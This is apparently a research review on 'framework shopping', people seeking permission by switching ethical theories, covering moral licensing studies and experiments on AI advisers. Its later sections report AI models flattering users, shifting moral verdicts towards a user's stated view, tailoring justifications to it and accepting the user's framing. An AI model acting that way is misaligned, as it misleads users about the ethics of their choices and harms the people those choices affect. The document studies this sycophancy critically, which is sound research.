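These studies are still the closest evidence on motivated switching between frameworks. Uhlmann and colleagues asked participants about general statements, such as "we should never violate certain core principles", as well as about the case. Agreement with such statements roughly separates deontologists from consequentialists. However, the researchers combined those answers with ratings of the case into a single score, so some of the shift may have been in participants' views on pushing Tyrone rather than their views on ethics in general.

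The participants also had a much easier task than a framework shopper. The experimenters gave them both principles, so they only had to agree or disagree, and never had to find a theory or ask anyone to apply it. Their motives were mostly political, and nothing in their own lives depended on the answer. The studies don't show whether a personal stake, such as a job abroad, would sway a person more than a stranger's name does or make him more suspicious of his own reasoning.

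A bigger gap is that nobody in these studies was seen to switch principles. Four of the studies couldn't have shown a switch, because they compared different people who had read different versions or seen different words. Study 2 could have, but its participants kept to their first principle almost perfectly. They had little reason to switch, since they said the two cases didn't differ in any way that mattered. Even so, their consistency suggests that people may be reluctant to drop a principle a minute after committing to it. A framework shopper has to overcome that reluctance, unless he treats each theory as something the adviser said rather than something he believed.

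People change principles quickly when their own interests change. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game about harvesting trees. The assistant would either help the worst-placed players or maximise the total harvest by helping the best-placed. After a round, the researchers moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again in the same session. In a study with 890 recruits, some had known their position when they first chose and were then moved to one where the same principle would deny them help. Among these participants, only 30% of those who had chosen to help the worst-placed kept that principle, as did only 33% of those who had chosen to maximise the harvest.

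Here the same person switches rules for a personal motive, and an AI system is involved. But the assistant gave no moral advice, and choosing a rule for personal gain is different from believing that the rule is right. Some participants may have known they were being selfish, whereas a framework shopper wants to be able to say that what he is doing is permissible.

Research on fairness comes closer to showing what people believe. *A matter of principle or a matter of money?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Luhan and colleagues asked people whether it was fair to redistribute income. As outside observers, people generally thought it fair to redistribute income received by chance and to let workers keep what they had earned. When the same people did the work themselves, high earners found it fairest to redistribute nothing, and low earners found equal shares fairest. The paper adds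 that self-interest influences people's fairness principles without replacing them entirely. *The Flexible Fairness* similarly found that people gave more weight to earned entitlement after they had performed better than after they had performed worse. Desert and equality are narrower than whole ethical theories, but both are respectable principles, and people seem to have relied on the one that benefited them.

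### Whether knowing more philosophy helps

Trained philosophers may not be steadier. Hutmacher and colleagues report conflicting research on whether better reasoners are less biased. Some studies find that they are, while others find that they use their skill to defend what they already think.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers pairs of familiar cases in different orders. In the Switch case, a person diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the Push case, he shoves a heavy man into its path, again killing one and saving five. People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch almost as harshly. People who see Switch first tend to accept it, but still condemn Push. Afterwards, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good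 end than as a foreseen side effect. This doctrine is the standard justification for treating the two cases differently.

In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases, about moral luck, to influence answers in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among those with a doctorate and some specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel took this to mean that philosophical skill shows less in applying stable principles than in choosing principles to justify judgements that have other causes.

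The finding about the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order still affected how people judged the cases. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The effect was no smaller among philosophers, or among people who were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. But the philosophers' support for double effect hardly changed, at 59% when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the earlier finding.

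Unlike the first study, the second had no moral luck cases, and it put problems about diseases and nuclear accidents between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without already knowing about this kind of research, which is too few to settle the matter. The 2015 study also found a different shift. Among philosophers who read a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, 32% later said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming him at a distance, compared with 22% of those who read about the push. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reported that later work had confirmed that order influences philosophers' judgements of cases. It remains doubtful whether order also shifts the principles they endorse.

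Even the 2012 result would cover only part of framework shopping, because none of these philosophers stood to gain from one answer. It would mean that principles can follow judgements about cases even when those judgements come from something as trivial as the order of the cases. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objected that some philosophers think ethics should work from cases to principles. Schwitzgebel replied that a person can reach a true principle this way and defend it well, but he was troubled that the judgements depended on something the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason. The son's wish for the job is partly different, since a utilitarian would count the benefit to him as a reason for the move, but that benefit is not a reason to think utilitarianism is true.

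### Wishes or beliefs about the facts

Much of this evidence could be explained another way. People often already believe the answers they want to be true, so when they favour those answers in an experiment, their choices may only reflect their earlier beliefs. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. For moral principles, the objection would be that participants who seem to change theories hold one theory throughout and disagree about the facts.

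This objection applies most strongly to Study 3 by Uhlmann and colleagues. A conservative might have thought that American commanders were better judges than insurgents of whether an attack would save lives, or that an American victory would do more good. A consistent consequentialist with those beliefs would approve of the American attack and condemn the insurgent one. That would explain his answers about the attacks, but not a change in his answers to the general statements. The combined score doesn't show how much his answers to the general statements changed.

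The trolley and lifeboat studies leave less room for factual disagreement. One man dies and 100 people live whichever orchestra is in the bus, and the man in the lifeboat is dying anyway. However, "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as White, and nobody asked participants whether wealth should count. A liberal who thinks the privileged should bear sacrifices first would be acting on a principle that the questionnaire didn't measure. But someone with that view should have treated the two men differently in Study 2, and almost nobody did. Study 4 answers the objection best in principle, because participants were randomly assigned to see different words and prior beliefs should have been similar in the two groups, but it also has the weakest method of the studies.

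The objection is weaker against the experiments on money. In the harvesting game, the researchers kept the rules the same and changed only who gained from them. In the experiment by Luhan and colleagues, people may have learned how hard the work was by doing it, but that should have moved high and low earners in the same direction, and they moved apart. Perhaps high earners credited their effort while low earners blamed bad luck. That would be a disagreement about facts, although it is suspicious that each group's belief would have favored its own interests.

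Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Celniker and Ditto tried to measure the effects of people's wishes and prior beliefs separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study of that policy. Some knew the study's results and some did not. Both wishes and prior beliefs affected the ratings. Both seem likely to affect the choice of moral principles too, though Celniker and Ditto studied how people judge evidence, and a person's beliefs and wishes may have shaped each other long before anyone measured them.

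Factual disagreement does not explain framework shopping well. The son describes the same promise and the same home each time, so his beliefs about them can't explain why he asks for a new theory. He may have learned something about the old theory from its verdict, and that is sometimes a good reason to drop it.

*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, a 2025 paper, argues that people construct their moral preferences as they go, in response to feedback and to how a question is framed, and that moving between utilitarian and other choices is not necessarily an error. This fits the order effects among philosophers quite well, but it fits the harvesting game less well, because people who were only forming their preferences as they went would not favour themselves so often.

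## What approval does to a person's later judgement and behaviour

An endorsement can affect a framework shopper through justification or moral licensing, which are easy to confuse. Justification makes him more confident that the act he asked about is acceptable, so he is more likely to do it and less likely to apologise for it. The son in the care-home example might move his mother because a utilitarian would permit it. In moral licensing, feeling or appearing moral because of one act frees a person to behave badly in another. The son might later skip his weekly visits because he feels that consulting three ethical theories has already shown that he is a conscientious son.

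Psychologists have studied moral licensing since 2001, and much of what they found has not held up. Only a few experiments have tested whether an AI's approval makes people feel justified, but they are large and their results are clearer.

### Credits and credentials

*Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010), a review of the early research, describes two accounts of how licensing might work. On the credits account, good deeds are like bank deposits that a person can later draw on to offset bad ones. He knows the later act is wrong but feels he has earned the right to do it. On the credentials account, good deeds change how he interprets the later act, so that it doesn't seem wrong to him. For example, a manager with a record of hiring Black employees may dismiss one of them and take his record as proof that his reason was her work and not her race.

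If licensing works through credits, a licensed person should judge the later act as harshly as anyone else, feel worse about himself afterwards, and eventually run out of credit. If it works through credentials, he should judge the act more mildly and could repeat it without feeling any worse. Merritt and colleagues expected credentials to matter most when the two acts belong to the same area of life, such as race relations, and credits to matter when they don't.

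The credentials account resembles justification, since in both cases the act stops seeming wrong. But an endorsement is a claim about the act, not evidence about the person's character as a credential is, so the utilitarian verdict on the care home would be the same even if the son had never done anything good.

### The experiments with job candidates

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported the first experiments on licensing, all with Princeton students. In Study 1, some students judged five sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart, and others judged milder versions about "some women". The first group rejected 4.15 statements on average and the second 2.49. All the students then imagined running a cement company and rated whether a sales job there suited one sex better, on a scale where 4 meant neither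 and 7 meant much better for men. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for those who had judged the milder ones and 4.6 for those who had seen no statements. Women's answers did not differ reliably between groups.

In Study 2, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a White man for some students and a woman or a Black man for the others. The students then considered either the cement job or a post in a police force where officers told racist jokes. Those whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man for the cement job or a White officer for the police post, scoring 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations.

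Study 3 tested whether the licence depends on other people knowing about the good deed. Its 30 students did the same two tasks, but some of them gave their second answer to a new experimenter who didn't know their first. Those students averaged 4.8, and students who dealt with one experimenter throughout averaged 4.9. Students with no credential averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves.

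Picking the best-qualified applicant takes no sacrifice and shows very little about a person's attitudes, yet it seemed to be enough to affect their later judgement. If so, asking a chatbot three questions about ethics might have the same effect.

### What happened when others repeated them

Early summaries of this research found evidence of moral licensing. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen licensed person would behave worse than a randomly chosen unlicensed one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

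But those studies averaged only about 81 participants, and an experiment needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Small studies often miss a real effect or exaggerate it, and if journals mostly publish positive results, the published average will be too high. The 2015 meta-analysis found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 meta-analysis that corrected for this bias in two ways. One correction extrapolates from the trend across small and large studies to a study with no sampling error, and gave an effect of −0.05. The other allows for unpublished non-significant results, and gave 0.18.

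Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing only in experiments that measured whether people later did something bad, not whether they did less good. Rotella and colleagues give the overall estimate from that analysis as 0.11.

Attempts to repeat particular experiments have mostly failed. In a 2009 study, people who wrote about themselves using words such as "fair" and "kind" gave less to charity afterwards. Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, tried to reproduce this kind of result with 105, 150 and 940 participants and failed each time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's Study 2 online with 932 Americans. In the scenario about race, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08 standard deviations. In the scenario about sex,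 the effect was reversed, by 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations, and people who had been able to pick a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. An earlier project, Many Labs 3, did reproduce Monin and Miller's result, but with a smaller effect.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) present the broadest check. They drew studies at random from the literature instead of choosing famous or doubtful ones, and repeated each with about 2.5 times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in only two of the 25 findings from the repeats (8%), and one of those two was only marginally significant. Of the other findings from the repeats, 18 (72% of the 25) showed no effect and five (20%) showed moral consistency, in which a good act leads to more good behaviour.

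### Whether it matters who is watching

Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where participants sit alone at a screen. Rotella and colleagues think this could explain the failures. They suggest that people license themselves mainly to manage their reputations. On this account, someone who has already impressed an observer can behave slightly worse in front of that person and still be well regarded, but a participant who is alone has no observer to impress.

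A meta-analysis tested this using 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, grouped by whether anyone could see what participants did. It corrected for publication bias by averaging 36 statistical models with different assumptions about that bias.

| Who could see the participants | Effects | Participants | Size before correction | Size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | About 0 |
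| Others were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Someone watched or would see their answers | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

After correction, the data from watched participants were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't. Across all the experiments, the corrected effect was slightly below zero.

The result for watched participants rests on only 11 effects, from experiments with about 50 people each, and the estimate of 0.51 has an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.79. The researchers also compared existing experiments and did not assign anyone to be watched, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the result. In contrast to this result, students in Monin and Miller's Study 3 behaved as if licensed in front of an experimenter who didn't know about their good deed. But that study had only about ten students in each group, so it is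 weak evidence.

If licensing depends on reputation, consulting an AI adviser in private should give the son little or no licence. He would be more likely to gain one by telling his sister that he had considered the ethics of the move very carefully. Telling his mother might work less well, because the people an act affects may be the hardest to reassure. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which a White man said "I'm not racist" before making a potentially offensive claim about African-Americans. White participants thought him marginally less racist for having said so, but Black participants thought him more racist.

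### Whether asking an adviser could earn a licence

None of the experiments in these reviews tested whether consulting an ethical adviser gives people a moral licence. Rotella and colleagues list five ways researchers have tried to create one: participants imagined a good deed, wrote about moral words, stated good intentions, recalled a good deed they had done, or did a good deed. They left out experiments in which people gained a licence from someone else's good behaviour. Monin and Miller also set aside cases where another person supplies the evidence that someone is moral, which is roughly what an approving adviser does.

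An AI adviser's approval may not license a user to behave worse later. In a follow-up to Monin and Miller's Study 1, 39 men read the sexist statements and rated only their ambiguity. They showed no licensing, which suggests that a person has to take a moral stand himself to gain a licence. A user who only reads a verdict may be in the same position, although one who feels proud of having asked may not be. Praise from others can also have the opposite effect. Merritt and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which children whom adults repeatedly called tidy littered less than those whom adults told to be tidy. An adviser that calls the son thoughtful might therefore make him more careful with his mother.

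How the son interprets the conversation may also affect what he does next. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), people tend to stay consistent when they think abstractly about how an act reflects their values, and to license themselves to behave worse when they think concretely about what they have done. The son may therefore feel bound to visit her if he concludes that he is someone who does whatever helps people most, but free not to if he concludes only that he has thought the ethics through. Licensing has replicated poorly, so the finding itself is uncertain and applying it to the son is speculative.

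People seem to look for moral cover before they need it. In experiments reported in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they were not racist. In one method, described in an earlier report of this work, participants saw two applicants and knew they would have to choose between them a day later. When the White applicant was better qualified, they described more of a set of ambiguous incidents as racist, presumably to show how sensitive they were to racism.

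This is the closest licensing research comes to framework shopping, because people sought reassurance with a particular act already in mind. But they sought evidence about themselves, while a framework shopper seeks a verdict on the act. The finding could also hold even if licensing has no effect, since people may look for moral cover that doesn't change what they do next.

Merritt and colleagues suggest that a licence can help people make painful but necessary choices, such as which of two equally sick patients to treat when there are resources for only one. If the son could no longer care for his mother safely, some reassurance might stop him from putting off a move that she needed, but the job abroad makes it harder to claim that this is his situation.

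### What an AI's approval does

The most direct evidence on approval from AI comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate was zero by design in one of the three sets of questions.

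The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum, where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of their actions or sided with the community. In Study 3, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with an AI instructed either to affirm or not to affirm their actions. Afterwards, everyone rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

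| Study | Participants | What else varied | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| 2b | 801 | Whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| 3 | 800 | Nothing | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects are measured in points on seven-point scales. In Study 3, the confidence intervals imply effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on participants' sense of being in the right and 0.25 on their willingness to repair. The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to either rating, even though participants trusted the AI less than the supposed human. Approval also made participants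 less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person (50%, compared with 75% after disapproval).

Cheng and colleagues cite Monin and Miller's work on moral licensing to explain why unwarranted approval might be harmful, but their experiments measure justification. Participants rated the same conflict that the reply had discussed and had no opportunity to misbehave in some other way, so the results don't depend on whether moral licensing exists.

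The researchers acknowledge several limits. They had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than approval making them confident. A neutral condition is hard to create because, as they had found, people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. The verdicts of a Reddit community reflect its users' norms, although the prevalence results held up when the researchers used judgements from paid online workers instead. All the participants were English-speaking Americans. Most outcomes were feelings and intentions that participants reported right after a single conversation, so the experiments can't show whether anyone failed to apologise a week later.

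A more specific problem for framework shopping is that these participants heard only one side. The son hears two prohibitions before an endorsement, which may leave him less sure of himself than a user whose adviser approved from the start. He is also asking about something he hasn't done yet, while the participants in Study 3 discussed something already done. The closest parallel comes after the move, when he could apologise to his mother for breaking his promise. If he believes the move was right, he may see nothing to apologise for, although a utilitarian can consistently think that the son should break the promise and then make amends.

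A result from Study 2b suggests that an endorsement from an ethical theory could affect people more than ordinary flattery does. Approval had a larger effect on participants who saw its source as objective, increasing their feeling of being in the right by a further 0.72 points and reducing their willingness to repair by a further 0.52. Participants often called approving models "objective" or "fair" when the models had only echoed them. "Utilitarianism permits this" sounds more objective than "you did nothing wrong" because the user can credit the verdict to a theory that predates his problem. But the researchers measured how objective the source seemed and did not vary it, so participants may have rated the source as more objective because they felt vindicated.

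### Whether the reasons make any difference

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether moral advice influences people more when it comes with an argument. In May 2023, 1,269 participants answered a question about a version of the Push case, in which stopping a runaway trolley means pushing a stranger off a bridge. Each participant first read advice, written by ChatGPT in December 2022, either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some saw only a recommendation, while others saw the same recommendation with several sentences of argument. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

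| Supposed source | Advised to push, with reasons | Advised to push, no reasons | Advised not to push, with reasons | Advised not to push, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |

The figures show the percentage of participants who judged it right to push the stranger. Changing the direction of the advice shifted this percentage by 43 to 59 points, while adding reasons made no significant difference. In three of the four comparisons, people followed the advice slightly less when it included reasons. Given the size of the groups, reasons are unlikely to have increased how often people followed the advice by much more than ten points, though a small increase is possible.

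Participants also rated how plausible the advice was, on a scale from 0 to 6. They rated ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with reasons and 3.29 without, even though the reasons hadn't made them follow it more. Among those who followed reasoned advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it 4.31, while people who thought the same words came from a moral adviser rated them 3.79. They also thought ChatGPT had less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues infer that people took the advice because it got them out of a hard choice, then persuaded themselves that it was convincing, particularly when they couldn't justify following it by the adviser's authority.

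This inference is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the source of advice, but participants chose whether to follow it. If some participants would follow a chatbot's advice only when they found it especially plausible, those who followed ChatGPT would give higher ratings even if they weren't rationalising. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional*, is also more cautious than the preprint and says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma".

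If the inference is right, a framework shopper may act mainly because the adviser gave him permission, and "go ahead" might have worked as well as a paragraph about aggregate well-being. The theory in the endorsement would matter more afterwards, by making the permission feel well founded and giving him something to tell his sister. Asking an adviser to explain its reasoning would then be a poor safeguard, since the explanation could leave his decision unchanged while making him more satisfied with it.

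However, the participants had nothing at stake in the trolley case, and most of them accepted whatever advice they got. If the son were like them, he would have accepted the Kantian prohibition and not asked a second question. Only people who resist advice they dislike would shop for frameworks, and Krügel and colleagues did not study such people. If the son holds unwelcome verdicts to a higher standard, as motivated reasoning predicts, reasons might matter only when the adviser forbids the move. An experiment to test this would have to give people advice for and against something they already wanted to do, with and without reasons.

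## How AI advisers treat a user who has already decided

Unlike the participants in the trolley experiment, the son in the care-home example has a reason to prefer one answer, and he may say which before he asks for a verdict. If he tells an AI adviser "I think I should move her", it can make framework shopping easier in three ways. It can shift its verdict towards his view, so that he needs fewer switches to get an endorsement. It can supply new reasons for his view, so that he doesn't need to know which theory would help. It can also argue for any framework he names with equal confidence, so that he can't tell from its tone whether one verdict is weaker than another.

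An adviser's bias towards its user also makes each endorsement less informative. Suppose this bias raised the chance of permission from the earlier assumption of 0.8 to 0.85 for an acceptable act, and from 0.3 to 0.4 for an unacceptable one. The likelihood ratio would fall from 2.67 to 2.13. After one endorsement, someone who started from even odds would then put the probability that the act is acceptable at 68% instead of 73%, even without switching frameworks.

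### Shifting the verdict

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user's stated view changes an AI adviser's advice. The study used 200 dilemmas from MoReBench on which reasonable people could disagree. Half were everyday problems and half were situations that an AI agent might face, and each came with one reason for an act and one against it. A script played the user in 48,000 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

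In two-thirds of the conversations, the researchers set the adviser's first reply to "Well, what do you think you should do?" and had the user answer either that he should act or that he should not. In the rest, the user gave no view. Every conversation ended with the user asking "So what do I do?" Another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers on a nine-point scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). On a sample of answers, its scores matched human raters' scores exactly 86% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 94% of the time.

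Both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted slightly towards the user's view, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. In single cases the shift reached 1.5 points, or 75% of the scale, which is about the distance from "no, don't do it" to "yes, do it". Some of these large shifts may be ordinary instability, since the models' answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the user's view. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly.

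The averages compare users who stated a view with users who didn't, but when the user stated no view, the adviser had already given its own answer to the opening question. Comparing users who said "I should" with users who said "I should not" avoids this problem. Tennant and colleagues' estimates imply that the odds of a more favourable answer were 1.85 times as high for the first group with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.77 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.61 times with GPT-5.4 Pro and 1.02 times with Claude. If Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an act in half of its conversations with people who opposed it, it would recommend the same act in 65% of its conversations with people who favoured it. That difference would help a user seeking approval on a borderline question like the son's.

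Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these figures describe advisers that many people no longer use.

Whether an adviser should ignore the user's view is also debatable. Tennant and colleagues count that view as morally irrelevant because it changes none of the facts of the dilemma. But the son knows his mother, so if he thinks the move is right, that could be a sign that the home is good or that she has softened about the promise. A sensible friend might therefore give his opinion a little weight, and a shift of a few per cent could be about right. A view he formed because he wants the job carries no such information, though, and the adviser can't easily tell which kind of view it has been given.

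### Having the last word

The order in which the user gave his reasons could reverse the verdict. Tennant and colleagues gave four models, including Claude, one reason for acting and one against. Swapping their order made every model switch between recommending the act and advising against it, in 13% to 22% of cases. The models tended to side with whichever reason came last, but the effect on their average scores was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Giving both reasons in one message instead of two also reversed the verdict in 10% to 24% of cases.

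This may help a framework shopper more than stating his view does. A person who gets an unwelcome verdict replies with whatever supports his side, so his best argument is usually also his latest. The son might open with the promise, because it troubles him, and mention the home's garden and waiting list after the first refusal, perhaps without realising that this order favours him.

However, the experiment didn't test repeated switching. The user stated his view once and never asked for a verdict under a different theory. The conversations also had at most five user messages, so they don't show whether the pull towards the latest message grows or wears off over ten or twenty messages.

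Claude's steadiness could reflect independence from the user or stubbornness, and there is some evidence of each. In the everyday dilemmas, relevant new facts moved its score by up to 0.4 points, compared with up to 0.66 for the other models, so it did respond to reasons. In the dilemmas about AI agents, new facts in favour of acting moved its score by only 0.15 points on average. Small talk about the weather did not change any model's verdict.

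In one published conversation, Claude resists a user's push to change its advice. A holidaymaker asks whether to expose a resort that is exploiting local people, and Claude recommends that he do so. He replies that he leaves in two hours, that armed guards search everyone's devices, and that surely he should drop the idea for good. Claude tells him to put his safety first, but adds that keeping quiet today is a different decision from giving up altogether, and that each of his messages has brought a new reason to do nothing. Claude was right about this user, whose last message came from a model instructed to change Claude's mind, but a frightened tourist telling the truth might have found the comment about new reasons unfair.

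### Supplying new reasons

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model changes its answer to suit the user. Tennant and colleagues add "moral deliberative sycophancy", in which the model also tailors its justification to the user's view. This is hard to detect in a single conversation, because a contested dilemma has respectable arguments on both sides and any of them may look like honest reasoning. Detecting it requires running the same dilemma with a different user and checking whether the model argues the other way just as readily.

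In one example, a user with a small budget is buying supplies for a charity event and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops. He tells Gemini 3.1 Pro that he thinks he should buy them. The reply has a section headed "Why your choice makes sense (The Utilitarian View)", followed by a shorter one with the case against. At the end of the conversation, the model tells him to buy the supplies, giving as one reason that he already feels this is the practical choice. The user never mentioned utilitarianism. The model picked the theory that supported him and put it first, so he got the result of framework shopping from a single remark.

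He might have received the same advice anyway. GPT-5.4 Pro, which hadn't heard the user's view, also recommended buying the essential items, provided he really couldn't get them another way. This is only one conversation with a different model, but it illustrates that a reply can sound accommodating without being wrong.

Tennant and colleagues had a model mark whether each reply contained statements that seemed to rationalise the user's view, such as "Since you have decided to proceed". It marked, for instance, a passage assuring a user that time pressure absolved him of "sweatshop guilt", and another advising an artist to think of an ordinary job as his "patron" so that taking it wouldn't feel like giving up. Such statements were more common when the user had stated a view, and most common in the reply straight after. The models that shifted their verdicts more also made more such statements.

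This measure is rougher than the one for verdicts. The check against human raters covered the nine-point scores but not these labels. The labelling model also found rationalising language in conversations where the user had expressed no view, so it was partly detecting the advisers' general habit of reassurance. Tennant and colleagues suspect that their own instruction to the advisers, "You are a model capable of reasoning", may have encouraged elaborate justifications. Some of the examples are also ordinary kindness, since an artist who has to take a job to pay the rent does nothing wrong by finding a bearable way to think about it.

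Facts about the situation can also influence which theory a model uses. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,000 invented workplace decisions and three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Describing resources as scarce made the models 12 percentage points more likely to endorse the decision, and utilitarian reasoning became 6.7 points more common in their justifications. When the description stressed severe outcomes, endorsement fell by 11.3 points and deontological reasoning became 2.4 points more common. The researchers call this "adaptive rationalization" and infer that models choose frameworks to fit their conclusions.

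That conclusion goes further than the results. A hospital with too few beds has good reason to think about outcomes, so a change of emphasis can be a proper response to a changed case. But the results matter for a user who supplies all the facts himself. If the son stresses that money is tight, he may get a more permissive verdict and a utilitarian argument for it without asking for either. He would also have trouble noticing this, because he sees only one version of the case. Even when 24 experts compared both versions, they detected differences due to the framing in only about half of the pairs.

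### Arguing any framework in the same voice

A framework shopper who names a theory needs the adviser to argue for it well. A small Google model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained to do this (October 2026) shows how such training can go wrong. Each training dilemma involved two duties, and a logic program had confirmed that no action could satisfy both as they were encoded. For each dilemma and framework, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and its reward did not depend on whether the verdict was right.

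This training made the model's verdicts steadier but did not make the model more independent of its user. The steadier verdicts might suggest a way to fix the order effects that Tennant and colleagues found, although swapping two options in a question is a simpler test than swapping reasons across a conversation.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked this with ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and colleagues that tests models on everyday requests for advice. One of its measures is moral sycophancy, which means siding with whichever party to a conflict is telling the story. A morally sycophantic adviser would tell the son that he may move his mother, but if she described the same quarrel, it would tell her that he had wronged her. The small model was morally sycophantic 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after, a negligible change.

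Another measure, framing acceptance, is how often the model goes along with the assumptions in the user's account. It rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Scores from a larger model on the same replies also showed a rise, of 4.3 points, but the two sets of scores differed widely on how often the problem occurred. If the son described the promise as something he said to calm her down, an adviser that accepted his framing would reason from that description without asking what she took the promise to mean.

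| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed when the options changed places (hard cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and that the easiest ones to find are in the user's message. They haven't tested this directly, but another of their results fits it. Showing the untrained model four worked examples, chosen to encourage direct and independent answers, cut moral sycophancy to 26.8% but raised framing acceptance to 29.0%. An adviser can therefore become less inclined to take the user's side while relying more on the user's version of events, and a developer who measured only moral sycophancy would miss the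 second change.

The training also pushed the model toward one style for every theory, with 86% of the stylistic features that the researchers tracked moving in the same direction under all five frameworks. Even under Kantian instructions, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that the method could produce "persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict", and they did not release the trained models.

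Equal confidence is sometimes appropriate. If the son asks what Kant's theory implies about breaking a promise for a better offer, a plain answer is more useful than a page of qualifications. But equal confidence misleads him when the theory is unclear about the case, as Kant's arguably is once the mother's condition has changed, or when he reads a confident account of a theory's implications as a recommendation.

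How far this applies to the chatbots people use is uncertain. The model was far smaller than the leading ones, the researchers trained each version only once, and no human rated how persuasive its arguments were. Companies also train their advisers for many things besides argument. The experiment does show that a model can become steadier and more decisive without relying any less on the user's account, so a firm tone is poor evidence that an adviser has thought independently about the case.

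### Switching frameworks within one answer

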